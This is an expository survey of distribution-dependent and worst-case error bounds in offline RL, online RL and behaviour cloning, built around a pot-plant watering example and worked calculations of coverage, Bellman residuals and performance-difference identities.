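# Distribution-dependent and worst-case error bounds in offline RL, online RL and imitation learning

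## Policies, data and the meanings of "worst case"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions. A program acts, its situation changes, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, it should learn a decision rule that makes its total reward as large as possible. In imitation learning, the program also learns a good decision rule, but it learns from an expert's behaviour and needs no rewards. Researchers in both fields prove error bounds, which limit how far the learned rule can fall short of a reference rule after a given amount of data.

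A distribution-dependent bound averages the error over one particular distribution of situations, typically the one that produced the training data. A worst-case bound takes the maximum error over a set of possibilities. A single theorem is often both, because it averages over one thing and takes the maximum over another.

### A plant and three mornings

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

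As an example, someone looks after a pot plant for three mornings. The state is whether the soil is dry, moist or waterlogged, and the actions are to water it or leave it. The soil is moist on the first morning. If the person leaves moist soil, it has an even chance of being dry the next morning and otherwise stays moist. If they water it, it becomes waterlogged. Dry soil becomes moist by the next morning if watered and stays dry otherwise. Waterlogged soil stays waterlogged under either action. The reward is 1 on each morning the soil is moist and 0 on any other morning.

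A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The horizon $H$ is the number of decisions in one episode, which is three here. The return $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of an episode under $\pi$. Under the policy "water only when dry", the soil is moist with probability 1 on the first morning, 1/2 on the second and 3/4 on the third, so the return is 2.25. The return of "never water" is $1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75$.

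Return is a single number for a whole episode. To judge individual decisions, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines two value functions. $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ to the end if the process is in state $s$ at step $h$ and $\pi$ chooses every action. $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity if the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ chooses the rest. Both are easiest to compute backwards from the last step. For "water only when dry", the value on the last morning is 1 with moist soil and 0 with dry soil. On the second morning, the value with moist soil is $1 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot 0 = 1.5$, and the value with dry soil is 1, because watering it secures the next day's reward. On the first morning, the value with moist soil is $1 + \tfrac12\cdot 1.5 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 = 2.25$, which agrees with the return. Watering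 the moist soil that morning would give $Q_1 = 1$, the reward for that day and nothing afterwards. One needless watering therefore lowers the expected return by 1.25, even if every later decision is right.

The remaining definition is the occupancy distribution, $d^\pi$, which records how often a policy visits each state and action when someone runs it:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Pr\nolimits_\pi[s_h = s,\, a_h = a].$$

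"Water only when dry" leaves moist soil alone on 75% of mornings and waters dry soil on the other 25%. "Never water" leaves moist soil alone on about 58% of mornings and dry soil alone on the other 42%. The return is $H$ times the average reward under $d^\pi$, which for "water only when dry" is again $3 \times 0.75 = 2.25$. Two policies with the same occupancy distribution have the same return, which is why so much of the theory compares distributions of states and actions.

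Some papers replace the fixed horizon with an infinite one and multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Then $1/(1-\gamma)$, which Chen and colleagues call the effective horizon, takes the place of $H$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon is 100.

### Who chooses the actions in the data

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a fixed dataset of records, each containing a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Theorists usually assume that the state–action pairs are drawn independently from a data distribution, $\mu$, and that the environment supplies the next state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) adopts this assumption as a simplification, since real logs consist of whole episodes whose successive records depend on one another. The paper argues for learning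 offline because the environment in many applications includes people, such as patients, students and website users. Nobody has an accurate simulator of them, and experimenting on them early in learning can do harm.

Suppose the dataset about the plant is a notebook kept by a neighbour who never watered it. The notebook includes mornings with dry soil and mornings with moist soil, but none on which dry soil was watered, so $\mu$ is zero for that combination, even though it occurs on a quarter of mornings under the best policy. More records from the same neighbour would not help.

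Online reinforcement learning removes that obstacle by letting the learner act. Before each of $K$ episodes, the learner picks a policy based on everything it has seen so far. It then runs the policy from a randomly drawn starting state and observes the states, actions and rewards that follow. With a new plant for each episode, it can find out what watering does by trying it, though it will waterlog some plants. The usual performance measure is regret, the total return lost during learning compared with running a comparator policy throughout. There is no fixed $\mu$, because the distribution of the data changes whenever the learner changes its policy. Another difficulty, which Chen and colleagues point out, is that the learner does not know in advance which states it can reach or how to reach them.

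Behaviour cloning also uses a fixed dataset, but of a different kind. An expert runs its own policy for $n$ episodes, and the learner sees the states and the expert's actions but no rewards. The learner then fits a policy by supervised learning, predicting the action from the state. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the expert can be any policy and need not be optimal. The guarantee compares the learner with the expert, so a learner that imitates a poor expert well still counts as successful. Data from a good expert also has gaps, because it leaves out states the expert avoids. A good gardener's notebook, for example, never shows what to do with waterlogged soil.

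In interactive imitation learning, the learner runs its current policy during each episode, and the expert records the action they would have taken at every state the learner reaches. A learner that overwaters therefore gets advice on how to handle waterlogged soil. The expert has to stay available throughout training, which can be expensive or impossible. Foster and colleagues, like many others, call behaviour cloning "offline" imitation learning and the interactive version "online" imitation learning. The name "online" is a little confusing, because the learner in online reinforcement learning sees rewards and has no expert to consult.

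### "With probability 1 − δ"

Nearly every result about these settings has the same shape: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ after $n$ samples. The simplest instance concerns a fixed predictor and its error rate. Test the predictor on $n$ independent cases and write $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}$ for the observed error rate and $\mathrm{err}$ for the true one. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

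$$|\widehat{\mathrm{err}} - \mathrm{err}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Jiang and Xie describe this inequality as the foundation of everything in supervised learning. Using it to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence requires about 18,400 test cases. Raising the confidence to 99.9% only about doubles that number, to 38,000, but making the estimate ten times as precise requires a hundred times as many cases.

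The probability $\delta$ refers to the draw of the dataset. In a fraction $\delta$ of possible datasets, the sample is so unrepresentative that the bound may fail. The error term, not $\delta$, accounts for the fraction of episodes in which a learned policy goes wrong. Because that term is an average over situations, a policy can satisfy its bound with 99.9% confidence and still fail in every episode that begins in one unusual state.

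Learning adds one complication, since the learner picks its predictor after looking at the data. The bound then has to hold for all candidates at once, and the number of candidates enters through its logarithm. For behaviour cloning with a deterministic expert and a finite class $\Pi$ of candidate policies, Foster and colleagues give

$$L(\widehat\pi) \lesssim \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $L(\widehat\pi)$ is the fraction of steps on which the learned policy disagrees with the expert, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The result assumes realizability: the class has to contain the expert's policy. Some candidate then makes no mistakes at all, which is why the error can shrink in proportion to $1/n$ here and only to $1/\sqrt n$ in the inequality for test cases.

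The number of samples a guarantee requires can include a factor so large that the guarantee is useless. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with importance sampling, which estimates the return of one policy from episodes recorded under another. It weights each recorded episode by how much more likely the new policy was to produce it. The number of episodes that their bound requires grows with $C^H$, where $C$ is the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. If the recorded waterer tossed a coin every morning and the new policy is deterministic, $C$ is 2. Over three mornings the factor is 8, and over fifty it is about $10^{15}$. The estimate still converges to the truth with unlimited data, so a theorem about the limit would not reveal the problem. For this reason, the theory states its bounds explicitly in terms of $H$, the number of actions and similar quantities.

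### What the maximum ranges over

A "worst-case" guarantee may take the maximum over states, environments, policies or sequences of data. These are different guarantees, and some are much harder to obtain than others.

A worst-case bound over states requires an estimate $\widehat V$ of the value function to satisfy $|\widehat V(s) - V^\pi(s)| \le \varepsilon$ for every state $s$, however rarely it is visited. Chen and colleagues prove such a bound for a learner that can query a simulator at any state. Up to logarithmic factors, $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples from each state are enough, so the total grows in proportion to the number of states. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot choose which states to sample. If the error is never negative and averages $\bar e$ under the data distribution $\mu$, we can conclude only that the error at state $s$ is at most $\bar e/\mu(s)$, which is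 too weak to be useful when $s$ is rare in the data. The classical theory of value functions uses maximum errors, but regression on a dataset controls only an average weighted by $\mu$. Jiang and Xie connect the two using coverage, the degree to which the data contain what a policy would visit.

With environments the question is how well any algorithm can do if the environment turns out to be the hardest in some stated class $\mathcal M$. The best achievable answer is the minimax error,

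$$\inf_{\text{algorithm}}\ \max_{M \in \mathcal M}\ \text{error of the algorithm in } M.$$

Proving an error bound for an algorithm shows that this quantity is no larger than the bound. Showing that it is no smaller takes a different argument, usually based on environments that are hard to tell apart using the data. For example, suppose moist soil left alone dries out overnight with probability 0.5 for one plant variety and 0.6 for another, and someone has to name the variety after observing ten independent nights. An inequality in Chen and colleagues' book, based on a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, implies that any method of guessing is wrong at least 34% of the time for one of the two varieties. If the right watering schedule depends on the variety, no method can reliably find it from those ten nights.

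A minimax bound is looser than necessary when the hardest environment is very different from the one at hand. Chen and colleagues show this with slot machines whose average payouts are unknown and lie between 0 and 1. They prove two bounds on the same algorithm's expected total loss. The first holds for any average payouts, and the second uses the gap between the best machine's average payout and the others'. For two machines whose average payouts differ by 0.5, a million pulls and $\delta = 0.01$, the first bound is about 64,000 and the second is about 645.

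A maximum over policies matters when nobody yet knows which policy will run, because the error should then be small under $d^\pi$ for every $\pi$ the learner might end up with. Much of the older offline theory ensures this by assuming that the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio of $d^\pi$ to $\mu$, is bounded across all policies. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this condition as requiring the data to cover all the state distributions that policies can induce. In the plant example, that would include plenty of waterlogged soil, which no sensible policy would produce. Spreading the data evenly over all states satisfies the condition, but the coefficient then grows with the number of states, and *A Tutorial* (2025) notes that the data requirement becomes enormous. Chen and colleagues consider coverage of every policy often unrealistic and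 possibly unnecessary, since the aim is to find one good policy, not to evaluate all of them.

In the harshest setting, an adversary picks the data one case at a time and may look at the learner's past answers before choosing the next. There is no distribution to average over, so the guarantee has to bound the number of mistakes on the sequence itself. The classical halving algorithm has such a guarantee. Suppose there are two actions and 1,000 candidate policies, one of which always agrees with the expert. At each new state, the learner follows the majority of the candidates that have made no mistake so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the surviving candidates are eliminated, so after nine mistakes only the right one remains. This limit holds for any sequence of states the adversary chooses, but it covers only the states in that sequence. It would still hold if the adversary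 presented the same state a million times and the learner found out nothing about the others.

Online reinforcement learning, as described above, involves no such adversary. The transition probabilities and the distribution of starting states are unknown but fixed. The distribution of the data changes from one episode to the next only because the learner changes its policy.

With these meanings apart, a bound can plainly be distribution-dependent and worst-case together. The behaviour cloning bound is one case. It holds in every environment and for every deterministic expert in $\Pi$, including the most awkward, but $L(\widehat\pi)$ counts disagreements only at states that the expert visits. Offline reinforcement learning has bounds of the same build. One of Jiang and Xie's concerns the Bellman residual, the amount by which a value estimate disagrees with the immediate reward plus its own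 estimate one step later. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the root-mean-square residual of the learned estimate satisfies

$$\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\mu}\big[\text{residual}^2\big]} \lesssim V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return and $\mathcal F$ is the class of value functions that the learner considers. Apart from the scale of the return, the right-hand side contains nothing about the environment, so the bound covers the worst environment that fits the theorem's assumptions on $\mathcal F$. The left-hand side is an average under $\mu$. A large residual at a state that the data almost never contain barely affects it.

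### From 1% error to 100% error

A predictor with low average error under $\mu$ can still be wrong on every state that a policy visits. Suppose $\mu$ is uniform over 1,000 states, and the predictor is right on 990 of them and always wrong on the other ten. Its average error under $\mu$ is 1%, and a test set drawn from $\mu$ will confirm this, more precisely as the test set grows. But on the states visited by a policy that reaches only those ten, its error is 100%.

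A short inequality, which Jiang and Xie state as a lemma in a more general form, accounts for the whole difference. Write $e(s)$ for the error at state $s$, and $d^\pi(s)$ for the share of time that the policy spends there. Then

$$\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,e(s) = \sum_s \frac{d^\pi(s)}{\mu(s)}\,\mu(s)\,e(s) \le \left(\max_s \frac{d^\pi(s)}{\mu(s)}\right)\sum_s \mu(s)\,e(s).$$

The error that the policy meets is at most the error on the data times the largest density ratio. If the policy divides its time equally among the ten states, it spends 0.1 of its time in each, where the data spend 0.001. The ratio is 100, and 100 times 1% is 100%. The predictor and the data stay the same for other policies, and only the ratio changes:

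| How the policy spends its time | Largest density ratio | Bound on its error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 1,000 states | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Evenly over the 990 good states | 1.01 | 1.01% | 0% |
| 5% evenly over the ten bad states, the rest evenly over the good ones | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| Evenly over the ten bad states | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Half in one bad state, half evenly over the other nine | 500 | 500% | 100% |

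The bound is exact in three of the rows. It is slightly loose for the policy that stays on the good states, because the inequality does not depend on where the errors lie. In the last row it exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative, even though the policy does no worse than the one above it. A policy with a large density ratio does not necessarily fail, but the data cannot be used to guarantee that it will do well.

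With only 1,000 states, someone could list the error in each state and notice the ten bad ones. When the states are camera images or paragraphs of text, hardly any state occurs twice, and the average error may be the only figure anyone can estimate. If the predictor wrongly predicts a high reward in the bad states, a policy that goes wherever the predicted reward is highest will go straight to them.

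## How prediction error turns into lost reward

A value estimate predicts rewards through the end of an episode, so an error at one step spreads to the estimates for earlier steps. Two identities describe exactly how such errors turn into lost reward, and they hold in every environment. The bounds for offline reinforcement learning and for imitation both build on these identities and differ mainly in how they bound the resulting sums.

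### Residuals along the policy's own path

Let $f_h(s,a)$ be any estimate of the action values $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$, however someone obtained it, with $f_{H+1}=0$. Write $f_h(s,\pi)$ for its average over the actions that $\pi$ would choose in state $s$. The Bellman residual at step $h$ is

$$e_h(s,a) = f_h(s,a) - r(s,a) - \mathbb E_{s'}\big[f_{h+1}(s',\pi)\big],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. The true action values have a residual of zero everywhere.

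Now run $\pi$ for an episode and average the residual over the state and action it reaches at step $h$. Since $\pi$ also chooses the next action, the last term becomes the average of $f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})$:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[e_h] = \mathbb E_\pi[f_h(s_h,a_h)] - \mathbb E_\pi[r(s_h,a_h)] - \mathbb E_\pi[f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})].$$

Add this up over all the steps. Every $f$ term after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is

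$$\mathbb E[f_1(s_1,\pi)] - J(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_\pi[e_h(s_h,a_h)] = H\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[e].$$

Here and below, the state includes the step number, so $d^\pi$ and $\mu$ are also distributions over steps. The gap between the estimated and the true return is the sum of the residuals along the policy's trajectory.

Suppose someone estimates the return of "water only when dry" from the neighbour's notebook. It has no record of anyone watering dry soil, so they assume that watered dry soil stays dry. Working backwards, they get 1.75, when the true return is 2.25. Only one residual on the policy's path is nonzero, the one for watering dry soil on the second morning. Their estimate there is 0, but the reward of 0 plus their estimate of 1 for the moist soil that follows is 1, so the residual is $-1$. Under this policy the soil is dry that morning half the time, so the gap is $-0.5$.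 The first morning's estimate is also off by 0.5, even though its own residual is zero, because it is calculated from the second morning's estimates. Their estimates for waterlogged soil could be wrong by any amount without affecting the sum, since this policy never produces waterlogged soil.

Rearranging the definition of $e$ shows that $f$ gives the exact action values of $\pi$ in an environment whose reward is $r+e$ instead of $r$. In the plant example, the estimate above would be exact if watering dry soil on the second morning carried an extra reward of $-1$. The error in the estimated return is therefore the expected total of these extra rewards, as the identity states.

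With discounting, $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the factor $H$, and $d^\pi$ gives later visits less weight. In *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, Munos (2007) uses the identity in matrix form, where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$. The value error is the residual multiplied by $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$. This matrix equals $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2P_\pi^2 + \dots$, so its entries are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state. Chen and colleagues show that each row sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a residual of at most $\delta$ everywhere causes a value error of at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

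### Comparing two policies

The residual identity concerns one policy and an estimate of its return, but analyzing imitation requires comparing two policies, the expert $\pi_E$ and the learner $\pi$. If the learner makes the first $h$ decisions of an episode and the expert makes the rest, the return is $J(\pi_E)$ when $h=0$ and $J(\pi)$ when $h=H$.

Compare the relay that hands over just before decision $h$ with the one that hands over just after it. Up to that point the learner makes every choice in both, so both reach the same distribution of states. The expert then chooses one action in the first relay and the learner chooses it in the second, and from there the expert finishes both. The difference in return is the average of $V_h^{\pi_E}(s_h) - Q_h^{\pi_E}(s_h,\pi)$ over the states that the learner reaches. Adding up all $H$ handovers gives the performance difference lemma:

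$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{s_h\sim\pi}\big[V_h^{\pi_E}(s_h) - Q_h^{\pi_E}(s_h,\pi)\big].$$

Nothing in the argument used the fact that one of the policies was the expert. Exchanging them and reversing the sign gives

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{s_h\sim\pi_E}\big[Q_h^{\pi}(s_h,\pi_E) - V_h^{\pi}(s_h)\big].$$

The loss is therefore a sum over the learner's states weighted by the expert's action values or, equivalently, a sum over the expert's states weighted by the learner's action values.

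Papers usually cite Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) for the lemma, though *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) also credits work by Howard from 1960. The lemma also follows from the residual identity if we use the expert's value function as an estimate of the learner's return. The reward plus the expert's value one step later is $Q^{\pi_E}$, so the residual is $V^{\pi_E}-Q^{\pi_E}$. *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning* (2019) derives the lemma this way, as a special case of an identity that holds for any function of the state.

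The two sums are equal, but they can assign the loss to different mornings. Suppose the expert waters only when the soil is dry and the learner waters every day. The learner's return is 1 and its loss is 1.25.

| Version of the sum | Morning 1 | Morning 2 | Morning 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's states, expert's action values | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Expert's states, learner's action values | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

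On the learner's states, the soil is waterlogged after the first morning, and no later action makes any difference. On the expert's states, the soil is still moist half the time on the second morning, and the learner would ruin it by watering it. Leaving moist soil alone that day and then handing over to the learner is worth 1.5, while watering it is worth 1, so the expected difference on the second morning is $\tfrac12\times0.5=0.25$.

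Which version suits a proof about imitation depends on the available data. The second version fits behaviour cloning because its sum runs over the expert's states, which a recording of the expert contains. However, it weights each mistake by the reward the learner loses if it continues with its own policy afterwards. That loss can be the reward of every remaining step, which is the source of the factor $H^2$ in the best-known bound for behaviour cloning. The first version weights each mistake only by the reward the expert could not recover if it took over afterwards, but its sum runs over states that may not appear in any recording of the expert. The learner can't compute the weights in either version because it sees no rewards. Viano and colleagues, who start from the first version, get around this by taking the largest value of the sum over a class of functions that they assume contains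 $Q^{\pi_E}$.

### Acting on an estimate

A learner that has estimated the optimal action values usually acts greedily, choosing in each state the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the estimate $f$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal action values $Q^\star$ everywhere. If $a$ is the greedy action in some state and $a^\star$ the optimal one, then

$$Q^\star(s,a^\star) \le f(s,a^\star)+\varepsilon \le f(s,a)+\varepsilon \le Q^\star(s,a)+2\varepsilon.$$

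The middle step holds because the greedy action has the highest estimate. If the optimal policy takes the expert's place in the first version of the lemma, every term is at most $2\varepsilon$, so the greedy policy loses at most $2H\varepsilon$, or $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ with discounting.

Singh and Yee (1994) published the discounted result in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, building on an earlier result by Bertsekas. Researchers had begun to replace tables of values with function approximators, and Singh and Yee wanted to rule out the possibility that tiny value errors could make the resulting policy arbitrarily bad. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the loss is at most 2, while the return can be as high as 100 if rewards are at most 1. They warn that a small loss of discounted return need not mean that the policy nearly succeeds. For example,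 with $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away has a discounted value of about 0.005, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much discounted return.

Singh and Yee also point out that nobody can compute $\varepsilon$ without already knowing the optimal values. The residual does not have this drawback, because its definition compares the estimate only with the reward and with itself. If the residual is at most $\delta$ everywhere, then $\varepsilon\le\delta/(1-\gamma)$, and substituting this into the bound gives a loss of at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. That pays for the effective horizon twice. The cancellation that proved the residual identity gives a better result when applied along the paths of two policies. Let $\pi$ be greedy for $f$, let $\pi'$ be any comparator policy, and take the residual with $\pi$ choosing the next action. Then

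$$J(\pi')-J(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{s_h\sim\pi'}\big[f_h(s_h,\pi')-f_h(s_h,\pi)\big] + H\Big(\mathbb E_{d^{\pi}}[e]-\mathbb E_{d^{\pi'}}[e]\Big).$$

If $f$ happens to be the true $Q^\pi$, the residuals vanish and this is the second version of the performance difference lemma. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a generalisation of the same kind, with an arbitrary function in place of the true action values. When $\pi$ is greedy, the sum is never positive, because no action has a higher estimate than the one $\pi$ picks. So

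$$J(\pi')-J(\pi) \le H\Big(\mathbb E_{d^{\pi}}|e|+\mathbb E_{d^{\pi'}}|e|\Big).$$

With a residual of at most $\delta$ everywhere, the discounted loss is now at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which for $\gamma=0.99$ is $200\delta$ instead of $20{,}000\delta$.

The inequality also shows that the estimate has to be accurate on the states that the greedy policy visits and on those that the comparator visits. Errors can make a bad action look good on the greedy policy's states, or a good action look bad on the comparator's. Munos, whose comparator is the optimal policy, remarks that a learner with a simulator can sample the greedy policy's states by running that policy, but cannot do the same for the optimal policy, which is unknown. A learner with only a fixed dataset cannot run either policy to sample its states.

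### Maximum error or average error

The quantity left to bound is $\mathbb E_{d^\pi}|e|$, an average over a distribution from which the learner has no samples. The crudest bound replaces the average with the maximum, $\mathbb E_{d^\pi}|e|\le\max|e|$. It holds for every policy and requires no coverage assumption.

The alternative is to change the measure from $d^\pi$ to the data distribution $\mu$:

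$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}|e| \le \sqrt{\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[e^2]} \le \sqrt{C^\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\mu}[e^2]}.$$

The first inequality holds because the mean of $|e|$ never exceeds its root mean square. The second applies the density-ratio inequality to $e^2$, with the concentrability coefficient $C^\pi$ as the largest ratio. Since $C^\pi$ multiplies the mean square, it appears in the final bound as $\sqrt{C^\pi}$.

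Take a horizon of 20 with rewards between 0 and 1, a policy with $C^\pi=25$, and an estimate of that policy's return. If the residual has a root-mean-square size of 0.01 on the data, the estimated return is off by at most $20\times5\times0.01=1$. If the residual is at most 0.01 everywhere, the estimate is off by at most $20\times0.01=0.2$. (The bound on a greedy policy's loss has two such terms, one for each policy.)

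The maximum-error bound is five times smaller, but it requires a stronger assumption. In each row below, the residual has a root-mean-square size of 0.01. It has the stated size on some share of the data and is zero on the rest. The last column gives the largest gap that any policy with $C^\pi=25$ could produce.

| Size of residual | Share of the data | Maximum-error bound | Average-error bound | Largest possible gap |
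|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 4% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |

In the second row, a policy can spend all its time on 4% of the data, since the ratio is then exactly 25, and the residual is 0.05 at every step. Improving on the average-error bound therefore requires knowing more about where the residual lies. In the last row, the maximum-error bound equals the largest possible return, so it is uninformative, while the average-error bound is unchanged.

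Munos's analysis puts the two bounds into one family. He measures the residual by the $p$-th root of the average of $|e|^p$, and changing the distribution used for that average then multiplies the bound by $C^{1/p}$. If $C = 25$, this factor is 25 for $p=1$, 5 for $p=2$ and about 1.4 for $p=10$. As $p$ grows, the factor approaches 1 and the error measure approaches the maximum of $|e|$, so a stricter measure of error depends less on coverage. His coefficient allows for any sequence of policies rather than a single one. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos, 2010) replaces the largest ratio with an average of the squared ratio.

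Changing the measure at every step of a proof can give a much looser bound than changing it once. *Generalisation in Multi-Task Offline Q-Learning* (Kausthubh and Bharadwaj, 2025) bounds the value error one step at a time. The error at step $h$, averaged over the data, is at most $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ times the error at step $h+1$ plus a new regression error, where $\lambda$ is the largest density ratio over all policies. With $\lambda=25$ and 20 steps, applying this bound back to the first step multiplies the last step's contribution by about $10^{16}$. The paper also states a final bound that grows only polynomially with the horizon, but this recursion alone does not imply it. The residual identity avoids the repeated multiplication by first summing the residuals under $d^\pi$, with no loss, and then changing the measure once.

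### What regression on samples delivers

Fitted Q-iteration, a standard offline algorithm, shows how the residual gets small in the first place. In its finite-horizon form it works backwards from the last step. Once it has $f_{h+1}$, it gives each record at step $h$ a target $y = r + \max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')$, which is the observed reward plus the best estimate at the observed next state. It then fits $f_h$ to these targets by least squares. For a fixed $f_{h+1}$, the expected squared error of a candidate $f_h$ splits into two parts:

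$$\mathbb E\big[(f_h(s,a)-y)^2\big] = \mathbb E_\mu\big[e_h^2\big] + \mathbb E_\mu\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid s,a)\big].$$

The second part is noise from the random next state and is the same for every candidate. Reducing the squared error therefore reduces the mean square residual under $\mu$. With enough records, the average over the sample is close to the average over $\mu$ for all candidates at once. If the class contains no exact fit, some residual remains however much data there is. Theorists also measure this shortfall as a mean square under $\mu$, as in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

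No comparable argument bounds the maximum error. A state that makes up one in 100,000 of the data distribution is missing from a sample of 10,000 records about 90% of the time. If the function class contains two functions that agree on every record but differ in that state, the data cannot distinguish them, and the fitted function may be wrong there by any amount the class allows. A small class can avoid this problem when its functions have only a few adjustable coefficients and the data determine all of them, because an error in a rare state would then also appear in common ones. A large neural network can generally fit the records and still be wrong elsewhere.

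The squared residual at any state is at most the mean square residual divided by that state's share of the data, but Munos considers such conversions from average to worst-case error very loose for large problems. With a million equally common states, a root-mean-square residual of 0.01 guarantees only that no residual exceeds 10.

The maximum error can stay large even with unlimited data. Munos gives the example of a corridor of $N$ states with a reward of 1 at each end and 0 in between. At every interior state the learner tries to move left or right and succeeds 90% of the time, and once it reaches an end it stays there. It estimates values with a straight line and starts from an estimate of zero, so its first regression target is 1 at the two ends and 0 elsewhere. Every straight line misses that target by at least 1/2 at some state, but the flat line at zero has an average error of $2/N$,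 or 0.002 in a corridor of 1,000 states. The same holds in later rounds. As the corridor gets longer, Munos's average-error bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, while the bound from the maximum error does not shrink.

The loss in that result is itself an average over starting states. Every fitted line in the corridor is flat, so all actions tie, and a greedy policy can move back and forth between the second and third states forever. With $\gamma=0.9$, an optimal policy starting in the second state earns about 8.9, while this policy earns nothing. This failure adds little to the loss when it is averaged over 1,000 starting states.

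Szepesvari and Munos, in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, call it "both unrealistic and unnecessary" to require a good approximation over the whole state space. The requirement is unrealistic for the reasons above. The maximum-error bound is correct, but it is of little use with a large function class because nobody can show that its premise holds. Whether the requirement is unnecessary depends on coverage. Regression can meet the premise of the average-error bound, but that bound also contains $C^\pi$, which depends on where the policy would go in an environment the learner knows only through the data.

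## Offline guarantees: coverage and pessimism

The bound on a greedy policy's loss contains one coverage term for the comparator and another for the greedy policy. Earlier theorists controlled the second term by assuming that the data cover every policy. From about 2020, theorists began instead to change the algorithm to lower any estimate based on few records. This removes the greedy policy's term from the bound, so the data need to cover only the comparator.

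### One policy or all of them

The concentrability coefficient $C^\pi$ is the largest ratio of $d^\pi$ to $\mu$ over state-action pairs. It is infinite if $\pi$ ever visits a pair that has probability zero under $\mu$. It can't be less than 1, because both distributions sum to 1, and it equals 1 only if $\mu = d^\pi$. The all-policy coefficient is the largest $C^\pi$ over all policies, and the single-policy coefficient $C^\star$ is the value for an optimal policy.

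Three neighbours' notebooks about the pot plant show how much these numbers can differ. The neighbour from the earlier example never waters. The second tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to water. The third follows the rule "water only when dry" but does the opposite on one morning in ten, chosen at random.

| Notebook keeper | $C^\pi$ of "water only when dry" | $C^\pi$ of "never water" | $C^\pi$ of "water every morning" | Largest over all policies |
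|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never waters | ∞ | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Tosses a coin | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Right nine times in ten | 1.37 | 30 | 100 | 100 |

The 1.37 is $1/0.9^3$, because leaving moist soil alone on the last morning takes three right decisions in a row, which the third neighbour makes 73% of the time. The 100 comes from watering waterlogged soil on the second morning, which happens in 1% of that neighbour's episodes. The coin-tosser's notebook has a much better all-policy coefficient, but the third neighbour's is better for finding the best watering schedule.

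Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, rank the coverage assumptions that theorists have used. The strongest gives every reachable state and action some minimum probability in the data. Bounding the all-policy coefficient is a similar requirement, although the resulting number can be smaller. The weakest requires only that the data include the states and actions that one optimal policy visits. They consider this arguably the least one can assume and still learn the optimal value accurately.

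### Counting only the errors a function class can make

The ratio of $d^\pi$ to $\mu$ does not depend on what the learner assumes about the environment. Suppose the reward is proportional to a dose, with an unknown constant of proportionality, and all the data come from a dose of 1. A policy that gives a dose of 2 has an infinite concentrability coefficient. But a reward estimate that is off by 0.1 at a dose of 1 is off by 0.2 at a dose of 2, so the data still limit the error at the higher dose.

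To capture this, we can take the maximum over the functions in the learner's class $\mathcal F$ instead of over states and actions:

$$C^\pi_{\mathcal F} = \max_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\big(\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[e_f]\big)^2}{\mathbb E_\mu\big[e_f^2\big]},$$

where $e_f$ is the Bellman residual of $f$. By the change of measure in the previous section, this never exceeds $C^\pi$. In the dose example, where there is only one decision, the residual is just the error in the estimated reward, and the coefficient is 4.

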